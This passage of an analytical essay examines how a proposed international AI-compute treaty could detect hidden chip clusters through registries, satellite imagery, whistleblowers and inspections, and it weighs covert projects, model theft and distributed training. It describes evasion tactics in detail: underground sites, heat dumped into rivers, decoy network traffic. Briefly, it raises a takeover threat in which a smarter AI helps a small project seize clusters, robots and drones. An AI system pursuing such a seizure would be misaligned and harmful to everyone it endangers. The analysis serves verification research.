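That would be hundreds of millions of devices. Astral Codex Ten considers it barely imaginable that the Chinese government could enlist so many, and thinks it could not do so secretly. For now, this is a good reason to leave consumer chips out of the count, but the estimate depends on current training methods. A tenfold improvement in training efficiency would reduce the share needed for an equally capable model to 0.5–1%, if consumer devices could use the new method as well as AI chips could.

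Consumer computing power is also growing, though much more slowly than AI computing power. At current rates it would double by the mid-2030s, or sooner if AI sped up the whole economy. Plan A treats roughly that level as the point where governments might have to act. They could cap production and let manufacturers trade permits, or require consumer chips that cannot train AI. Chip accounting would then have to cover a much less concentrated industry, at least until the redesigned chips replaced the old ones.

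### Better algorithms and stolen models

Better algorithms also lower the amount of hidden computing power that matters. A member of the AI Futures Project imagined a covert project making algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient over the 2030s, during a long halt. Progress on that scale would reduce the 96,000 H100s in the table to between about 1,000 and 10,000.

Several critics in the same online discussion fear a more sudden change. One argues that researchers will probably find a learning algorithm so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. To delay that discovery, this critic would restrict the circulation of AI research. Another participant replied that if the American and Chinese governments both had such an algorithm, each could run it without the other knowing. In that case, even a registry with very few errors would offer little protection.

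Another participant thinks this is unlikely because about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on scale. On this view, researchers discover most improvements by running large experiments, or the improvements help only in large models, so a small hidden project could neither make nor use many of them. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement because the leading companies keep much of their research secret. Plan A would make that research public, which would help inspectors follow progress but would also give the results to a covert project. To counter this, Plan A would have regulators slow algorithmic progress and steer companies toward kinds of progress that are hard to copy, such as large collections of training tasks.

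A government could avoid most of the computing needed for training by stealing a finished model. Sixteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, have 1,280 gigabytes in total, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter. A cluster small enough to be legal under the draft treaty could therefore run one copy of such a model, though it could not serve many users. In the Plan A scenario, the parties resume scaling in January 2030 only after becoming confident that theft is preventable, and Larsen asks whether they could tell this early on. Larsen also calls for better estimates of how much a developer can gain from distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. If theft or distillation works well, the significant quantity is closer to the number of chips needed to run a model than to the number needed to train it.

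### Slow projects and large rivals

A hidden cluster may be able to train one large model but still be too small to win a race to build the leading one. Developing a leading model takes many experiments, failed runs and, increasingly, AI systems that do part of the research. Rivals would do the same work with far more chips. In Plan A's scenario, about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research, which is 200 times the covert project's total.

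Larsen gives a rule of thumb for what this disadvantage means during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems rapidly improve AI. The project's best guess is that ten times less computing power makes the process about six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship held at larger ratios,

slowdown = 6^(log₁₀ of the ratio in computing power)

A ratio of 200 gives about a 62-fold slowdown, and the ends of the interval give 18-fold and 120-fold. These numbers are very rough because no one has tested the rule even for a tenfold reduction.

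Whether the slowdown is enough depends on how long the agreement must last. Suppose an unrestrained intelligence explosion using all the lawful research chips would take six months. A covert project 62 times slower would need 31 years, but one only 18 times slower would need nine. Plan A is meant to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, so under the less favorable assumption, the covert project could finish before the delay ends. It might finish even sooner with published research or a stolen model. The rule supports the view that a few hundred thousand hidden chips are a poor basis for a secret race, but the margin is smaller than the ratio of 200 suggests.

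The comparison also depends on rivals continuing to use their chips. A commenter asked the AI Futures Project why governments should not dismantle the chip industry and destroy many existing chips. A project member replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make a covert project with 100,000 GPUs matter more. Such a project would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, the member argued, but after a long halt it might be the only one close to automating AI research. The commenter was less worried, partly because most chips probably break after about five years of use and a covert project would have nowhere to buy more.

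Governments have to find more of the hidden chips under a stricter agreement. If they destroyed 99% of the 200 million H100-equivalents, a hidden 100,000 would rise from 0.05% of the total to about 5%.

But a large stock of lawful chips is dangerous in other ways. Larsen cites an objection by Tom Davidson, who compares the stock to dry tinder because companies could quickly use the chips for forbidden research if the agreement collapsed. The commenter who favored dismantling the industry added that a small hidden project with a smarter AI could try to seize some of the declared clusters and the robots and drones around them. Such a project would have much less to seize in a world without advanced computing.

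A government could also misuse the lawful chips without moving them. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they divide their computing power between research and other work. In their example, research that makes models more capable falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error in these disclosures to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. Across the present stock, a 6% error would be 2.4 million H100-equivalents, four times the 600,000 that would go untracked at a rate of 1.5%. If auditors cannot do better than 6%, hidden data centers may be the smaller problem, and reducing the untracked share to 0.1% would add little.

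Even a small hidden stock of chips matters if inspectors can make declared sites nearly useless for forbidden training. Once they have slowed such training a thousandfold at those sites, a hidden 0.1% of all chips could do roughly as much of it as all the declared chips together. Further restrictions on the declared sites would then bring almost no benefit unless inspectors also found more of the hidden chips.

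### Deciding how much uncertainty to accept

Governments can use calculations like these to estimate how likely a given violation is to succeed, but they still have to decide how much risk to accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this difficulty between 1958 and 1963, when they tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Analysts using seismometers could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so American negotiators wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some suspicious tremors. They asked for about 20 visits a year at first, then for eight to ten, and by early 1963 for seven. The Soviet government, which regarded the visits as a cover for spying, offered two or three.

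Suppose a country has 100 unexplained tremors in a year and ten of them are secret nuclear tests. If inspectors visit sites at random and recognize any test they visit, three visits have a 27% chance of exposing at least one test, seven have a 53% chance, and 20 have a 90% chance. Better seismometers would improve these odds by reducing the number of unexplained tremors. But no seismologist could say whether a 27% chance of exposure would deter a government from cheating, or how much ten small tests would change the military balance.

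Americans disagreed about how much secret Soviet nuclear tests would matter under a test ban. Supporters of a ban thought that a few small tests would gain the Soviet Union little, and that unlimited testing by both sides was more dangerous. Opponents thought that even a modest secret program might produce an important advance. The same disagreement would arise over hidden chips. A government that mainly fears falling behind could tolerate several hundred thousand H100-equivalents unaccounted for, as long as its own companies were using many millions. A government that believes a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone would want far fewer unaccounted for, regardless of which side had more legal chips.

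The two countries never agreed on a number. In August 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect violations from outside the other's territory, but left underground tests legal. To win over the American military, President Kennedy promised to maintain the weapons laboratories, improve detection and stay ready to resume atmospheric testing if the Soviet Union broke the treaty. Governments that could not agree on how many missing chips to tolerate could make a similar compromise. They could ban only training runs too large for the missing chips to carry out, and keep enough lawful computing power to respond if someone cheated.

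## What searching adds when chips are tracked

Random checks and location signals test only the chips in the registry. Inspectors can find a site full of unregistered chips only by looking for the site itself, or for the people, power and equipment that keep it running. A search can also find registered chips that somebody has moved, which gives inspectors a second chance to catch them when the tracking fails.

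### Photographs from space

For the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a trained imagery analyst examined how data centers of at least 50 to 100 megawatts look in ordinary satellite photographs. In images with half-metre pixels, the typical signs are large halls with pale, flat roofs, cooling towers with big circular fans, rows of backup generators, and electrical substations. A similar hall with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. But in hot countries the substations may be indoors, and some of Amazon's designs show no clear cooling equipment.

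The analyst first followed the construction of a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In late April 2025 its builder, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel looked nearly complete only in August. The images showed that Khazna's declaration was false or at least very generous. They would have been much less useful for discovering the site. In May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, the only signs of work were two fenced yards and some storage units, which could have belonged to almost any building project.

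At the other site, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the analyst tried to work out how much power the data center could draw. The local utility had published the capacity of two substations. A third was about as large as the one rated at 150 megawatts, so the analyst inferred a similar capacity, which was consistent with the utility's later statements. Epoch AI's method, which starts from the visible cooling equipment, gave a range of 200 to 500 megawatts for the whole site, against a published figure of 300. Another 20,000 H100s would draw about 24 megawatts, too little to detect within a range that wide. A state could therefore add a hidden cluster to a large data center that it had declared for other work, and nobody could detect it from the cooling equipment on the roof.

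Aerial photographs exposed one violation at Colossus in April 2025, but the people who commissioned the flight already knew where the data center was. The photographs showed 35 gas turbines where xAI had permits for 15, and after public complaints the company began removing the extra ones.

The Federation of American Scientists concludes that satellite photographs are better for following construction than for finding unknown sites or monitoring them once they are running. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months to go from concept to operation, so satellites have many chances to photograph one before the roof goes on. Early images may show how many rows of racks the owner plans to install. A state that puts its chips in an existing factory avoids most of the construction that satellites could see.

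Chips turn almost all of their electricity into heat, which is harder to conceal than the hardware. The study leaves thermal images to future research, but notes that HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can record heat in pixels as small as 3.5 metres. Such images might show whether a data hall is working or empty, but not whether it holds AI chips or ordinary servers. A state could also send the heat elsewhere, such as into a river. If a cluster of 100,000 H100s released 120 megawatts into a river carrying 1,000 cubic metres of water a second, the river would warm by about 0.03°C.

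### Searching a whole country

Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, covering a country the size of China or the United States once would cost about $140 million, and covering it every month would cost $1.7 billion a year. Searchers could save most of this by starting with free images. At Ajman, free images with ten-metre pixels showed the outline of the site and the disturbed ground. Governments with their own reconnaissance satellites have little need to buy images.

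Sorting real data centers from false leads is harder. If a country has 200,000 large industrial buildings, one of which is a hidden data center, and software wrongly flags 1% of the others, searchers have about 2,000 false leads to rule out. The software that Koopmanschap and Barten describe did well on a small sample, but the Federation of American Scientists considers automatic detection mostly conceptual currently because so many industrial buildings look like data centers.

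404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI narrows its search with building permits and other local legal records. Epoch AI also uses owners' statements. It concluded that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were running at Colossus 2 partly because the batteries and turbines looked ready and Elon Musk had posted about the site. A government hiding a data center would not publish its permits or announce its chips.

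Outsiders might still estimate the size of a data center they already knew about in a secretive country, but that would not show how many others exist. The known site would look the same even if the country had ten smaller data centers that nobody had noticed.

A site's electrical power is also an imperfect measure of its computing capacity. Huawei's best chips do less computation per watt than Nvidia's, so two sites with identical cooling towers can differ greatly in capacity. Searchers need to know which chips are likely inside, and production and delivery records are the best evidence.

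### Buried sites and ordinary equipment

Satellite images are least useful when a state can build underground at a site that already has a reason for secrecy. A speculative essay, *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, argues that a military complex in southwest Beijing would be a convenient place to hide a very large AI data center. The complex covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the size of the Pentagon, and images indicate underground construction there. There is no public evidence of AI computing at the site, and a military headquarters has plenty of other uses for tunnels. Images can show that the complex is large enough for such a data center, but other governments would need a source there or permission to visit to learn what is inside.

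Even an underground data center needs transformers, pumps, cooling units and cables, and buying them could reveal it. An operator that wanted full backup power for 120 megawatts would have to buy about 40 diesel generators of 3 megawatts each, and a supplier might remember the order. But hospitals and factories buy the same generators, and a training run can do without them because developers save their progress and can resume after a power cut. The high-speed switches that link thousands of chips are more distinctive, though a state with its own electronics industry could get them without placing an unusual order abroad.

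Power purchases are also ambiguous evidence. A utility would notice a new customer using 120 megawatts, but a government that owns the utility can alter the bill or build the data center next to a power station. Equipment and electricity records are therefore most useful where suppliers are foreign or independent of the state.

### Whistleblowers and spies

A covert project depends on people keeping quiet. If each of *n* people independently has a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, then

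chance that nobody exposes it = 0.99ⁿ

With 20 people the secret has an 82% chance of lasting the year, and with 200 it has a 13% chance. These figures overstate the chance of a leak, because a government would choose loyal staff and could threaten their families, and the same threat would silence many of them at once. Still, far more people could leak a large project than a small one, and a leak can reveal an address that satellite analysts would have missed.

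Such leads have already helped reporters and prosecutors uncover chip diversion. Epoch AI used indictments and investigative journalism to compile evidence of diverted chips with roughly a quarter as much computing power as the chips China had bought legally or made itself. Much of that evidence concerns companies trading for profit, whose employees and customers had less to fear than the staff of a secret government project.

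Intelligence agencies have more reach, though estimates of their success rate are mostly guesswork. In a discussion hosted by the AI Futures Project, one commenter put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert AI project at more than 70%, assuming governments took the danger seriously enough to dismantle the chip industry. Intelligence agencies missed most of a large nuclear program in Iraq, which is a reason to be less confident. The Institute for Progress recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI computing power, which would not depend on another government's cooperation.

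### Thousands of small sites

A state could also avoid building anything large enough to notice. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines a gap in a draft treaty written by others at MIRI. The draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents also applies to separate machines that work together or have connections faster than 25 gigabits a second. Training one model on thousands of unregistered clusters would therefore already be illegal under the draft, but inspectors who found one cluster would struggle to prove that it belonged to a network if its owner denied it.

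One researcher reviewed published experiments on distributed training and built a simulator to extrapolate their results to larger networks. A proposed second limit would require a cluster to register if its chips together had more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Without this limit, an evader could choose older chips that have plenty of memory for their speed. About 50 of Nvidia's A100s match the computing power of 16 H100s, but at 80 gigabytes each, they have 4,000 gigabytes of memory. The memory limit would allow only 16 of these A100s at each site, so the evader would need about three times as many sites.

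MIRI reports that, for the networks in the simulation, the new limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model and multiplies the number of sites by five, to tens of thousands, all of which technicians would have to set up and maintain. According to the summary, such a network would probably be discovered because governments would already have collected most chips, one of the many technicians might report it, and a challenge inspection at one site might reveal connections to the rest. An evader could obscure those connections with decoy traffic and private networks, which by the summary's own account would make the inspectors' work difficult.

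MIRI concludes that secrecy is highly unlikely. The argument is strong for a network of that size, but the size estimate extrapolates from experiments to a scale nobody has tried. A better training method could reduce the number of sites and therefore of potential witnesses. Two of the three reasons also depend on searching, because the technician's report and the inspection both concern sites that were never in the accounts.

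Random visits are more likely to find part of a cluster if it has been split up. Suppose 30,000 small sites are scattered among 30 million buildings, or one in every 1,000. Then 3,000 random visits would have a 95% chance of finding at least one site. If all the chips were in a single building, 3,000 visits would have a 0.01% chance of finding them. Most governments wouldn't let foreign inspectors walk into thousands of randomly chosen offices and homes, but they might let their own police do it while the inspectors watched.

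### The covert project in Plan A

Searching is part of Plan A from the beginning. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide to the scenario, describes the first year of the deal, which starts with public declarations by the biggest buyers and sellers. By the end of that year, every company with more than 0.001% of the world's computing power, about 2,800 H100-equivalents, has accounted for its holdings. About 1% of the computing power ever sold remains untraced, mainly because smugglers kept no customer records and owners threw chips out. Analysts find half of that in data centers they identify in satellite images. Governments then offer money and amnesty for the rest.

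These figures imply a world stock of about 280 million H100-equivalents, so the satellite search finds about 1.4 million that could not be traced through sales records. That is a lot of computing power, though people often credit the plan's success to chip tracking. The 1.4 million is an assumption of the scenario, since nobody has carried out such a search.

In one branch of the scenario, China runs a covert project beneath a hydroelectric dam, where electricity is available on site and the river can carry away the heat. According to the AI Futures Project's modeling, a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. An effort that began earlier might divert more.

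The team still expects such a project to fail. It would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. It would struggle to get research help from the expert-level AI systems in lawful data centers, because monitors there would notice its requests. It would also have to stay hidden for years. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the hidden chips would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

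The team's best guess is that a covert project has about a 10% chance of building AI that outperforms the top human experts, undetected, before 2040. The team puts the chance that the deal itself collapses or becomes much weaker by then at about 50%. By these estimates, a secret data center is a smaller danger than an open breakdown of the deal. But the team's 10% estimate already assumes that spies and others would be searching for the project, so it doesn't show that chip accounting would be enough. Although accounting limits how large the project can be at the start, how long it can continue depends on the search.

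### What a clean result is worth

Suppose other governments think there is a 10% chance that a state has a hidden data center, and that the accounts would expose 80% of such sites. The accounts come back clean. Out of 1,000 such states, 100 would have a hidden site and 20 of those would pass, along with all 900 honest states. The chance that a state with clean accounts is hiding something is therefore

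20 ÷ (20 + 900) ≈ 2.2%

Suppose an independent search that finds half of all hidden sites also finds nothing. Such a search would miss 10 of the 20 cheats, so the chance of cheating falls to 10 ÷ 910, or about 1.1%. The search has halved a risk that was already small, and a government might reasonably decide that this wasn't worth the expense.

The result changes if the chips never entered the accounts. A state that hid its chips before the baseline inventory, or made them in a secret fab, will have clean accounts however well inspectors check them. All 100 cheats pass along with the 900 honest states, so the chance that a state that passes is cheating stays at 10%. Only the search reduces that chance. It catches 50 of the cheats, which leaves 50 among the 950 states that pass, or about 5.3%.

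In practice nobody would know which kind of chips a hidden site contained. The last row of this table assumes that six of the ten percentage points come from recorded chips and four from unrecorded ones:

| Chips in the hidden site | Chance at the start | After clean accounts | After a failed search as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded, then moved | 10% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Never recorded | 10% | 10% | 5.3% |
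| Could be either | 10% | 5.5% | 2.8% |

In the mixed case, if the accounts show no discrepancies, unrecorded chips make up more than three-quarters of the remaining risk. A state that knows the registry is good will also prefer unrecorded chips, so better tracking moves the real situation closer to the middle row.

The search helps this much only if it fails for different reasons than the accounts do. If inspectors search only where the accounts show a discrepancy, they won't search at all when the accounts are clean, and the last column never applies. Repeating a search may not help either. A satellite survey that misses half of all hidden sites because they are underground will miss the same ones next year.

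### Deciding what a discrepancy means

So far the example assumes that honest states never have unexplained gaps in their accounts, but some will. Suppose 30% of them have a gap because of lost paperwork or scrapped servers. If a gap appears, the chance that the state is cheating with recorded chips rises from 10% to only about 23%. Someone then has to decide whether to demand an inspection, accept an explanation, or accuse a government that is probably innocent.

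Critics of Plan A say its weak point is that officials have to interpret the evidence its instruments produce, often when they badly want the agreement to survive or are afraid of starting a crisis. In the hypothetical failures that the scenario itself describes, the monitoring mostly works and people explain the warnings away, which more sensors would not solve.

A possible reply is that inspectors don't have to be right every time, because a government considering a violation has to worry about the one time they are. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* borrows a condition from cryptography, where Aumann and Lindell studied opponents who cheat only if they expect to stay hidden. Such an opponent will not cheat if

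chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

If a government would lose five times as much from being caught cheating as it would gain from succeeding, a detection chance above 20% is enough to deter it. Several imperfect methods together might reach that. But detection deters cheating only if it has consequences. If inspectors would notice a violation 30% of the time but other governments would accept half of the excuses, the chance of facing consequences is 15%, which is too low to deter the government.

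A cued search can make the decision easier. If inspectors visit the suspected place and find a hall full of running chips, officials will find that much harder to interpret innocently than a gap in a database. If a search that would detect half of such sites finds nothing, the 23% suspicion falls to about 13%, which is still higher than before the gap appeared. Governments would therefore have to decide in advance how many unsuccessful visits close a case. Otherwise the accused state could reasonably complain that no result would ever clear it.

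### How each method corrects the other

Searchers can use chip records to decide what to look for. If 100,000 H100s are unaccounted for, they would look for about 120 megawatts of power and cooling, at one site or spread across several. Satellites are useless for finding 500 missing chips, so inspectors should start with the last owner. Declarations also remove thousands of legitimate data centers from the list of suspicious buildings.

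Searches also test the chip registry. If inspectors find an undeclared cluster and its serial numbers are in the registry, somebody moved recorded chips and the regular checks missed it. If the serial numbers are not there, either the initial inventory missed the chips or a factory made them without recording them, and there may be other unrecorded chips. Finding even one cluster of unrecorded chips should make everyone less confident in every clean result from that country.

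With enough discoveries, inspectors could even estimate how many sites they have missed. Biologists do something similar when they count fish by catching, marking and releasing them:

estimated total = found by records × found by search ÷ found by both

Suppose sales records lead inspectors to 40 undeclared clusters, and a separate satellite search finds 30, of which 20 are also on the first list. The records caught two thirds of the clusters the satellite search found. If they caught the same share of all undeclared clusters, the estimated total is 60. The two methods together have found 50, so about ten are still missing. This method would work best in the first year, when many undeclared clusters would belong to owners who were careless or slow. It would tend to underestimate deliberate concealment, because a state that takes care to keep chips out of the sales records will also try to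 hide them from satellites.

### Three policies

Governments could rely on accounting alone, add searches when they have a lead, or keep looking everywhere as a matter of routine.

| Policy | Main costs | Intrusiveness | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting alone | Registry, and inspectors at fabs and declared sites | Mostly limited to chip makers and owners | Recorded chips |
| Accounting with cued search | The same, plus a team ready to travel | Occasional visits to undeclared places, possibly military ones | Recorded chips, and unrecorded ones that produce a lead |
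| Accounting with standing broad-area search | The same, plus continuous imagery and analysts | Low from space, very high if it includes routine visits | All of these, and large visible sites without any lead |

Cost is unlikely to be the deciding factor. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing Plan A, say the first verification hardware for data centers would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data center. All three policies would include that expense. Even the monthly commercial images priced above, at $1.7 billion a year per country, would cost less than the roughly $3 billion that 100,000 H100s were worth in 2025.

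A more important drawback of searching is its intrusiveness. Astral Codex Ten defends chip regulation against the charge that it would create a surveillance state. The defense is convincing as long as the rules apply to a few factories and data centers, but it would not cover inspectors who visit ordinary buildings at random. A government with real military secrets would also object to visits that have nothing to do with its own conduct.

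The best argument for relying on chip accounting alone is that rivals might agree to it. They would know in advance which buildings foreign inspectors could enter, and nobody could use a vague suspicion to get into a submarine base. Accounting would be enough if inspectors had reconstructed the baseline well enough to show that the missing chips were too few for a forbidden project, and if states had other good grounds to rule out secret fabs. A treaty that banned only the very largest training runs could meet the first condition more easily than one with a limit of 10²⁴ operations. Even if the treaty gave no right to search, states would continue to watch each other with satellites and spies.

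Adding cued searches to tracking lets inspectors resolve the discrepancies that any large registry will produce. Inspectors intrude only where they have a reason, and honest governments can clear themselves. This policy could suffice if leads arrived early enough and came from sources outside the registry, such as defectors, foreign suppliers or intelligence agencies, because inspectors would depend on those tips to find unrecorded chips. It would also need a firm right of access, since a state that can delay a visit for two months can finish most of the 87-day training run in the earlier example.

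A standing search is most valuable when the chip records are new or when a state might have its own source of chips. Governments can use it to find a large data center that no one has reported and no record points to, and to watch for construction that would take two years. It would suffice as a backstop if a dangerous project needed big sites above ground. If a few hundred chips in an office would be enough for the project, or if the state could put 100,000 of them under a dam, more satellite images would add little. Governments would then have to rely on informants or on inspection powers they might be unwilling to grant each other.
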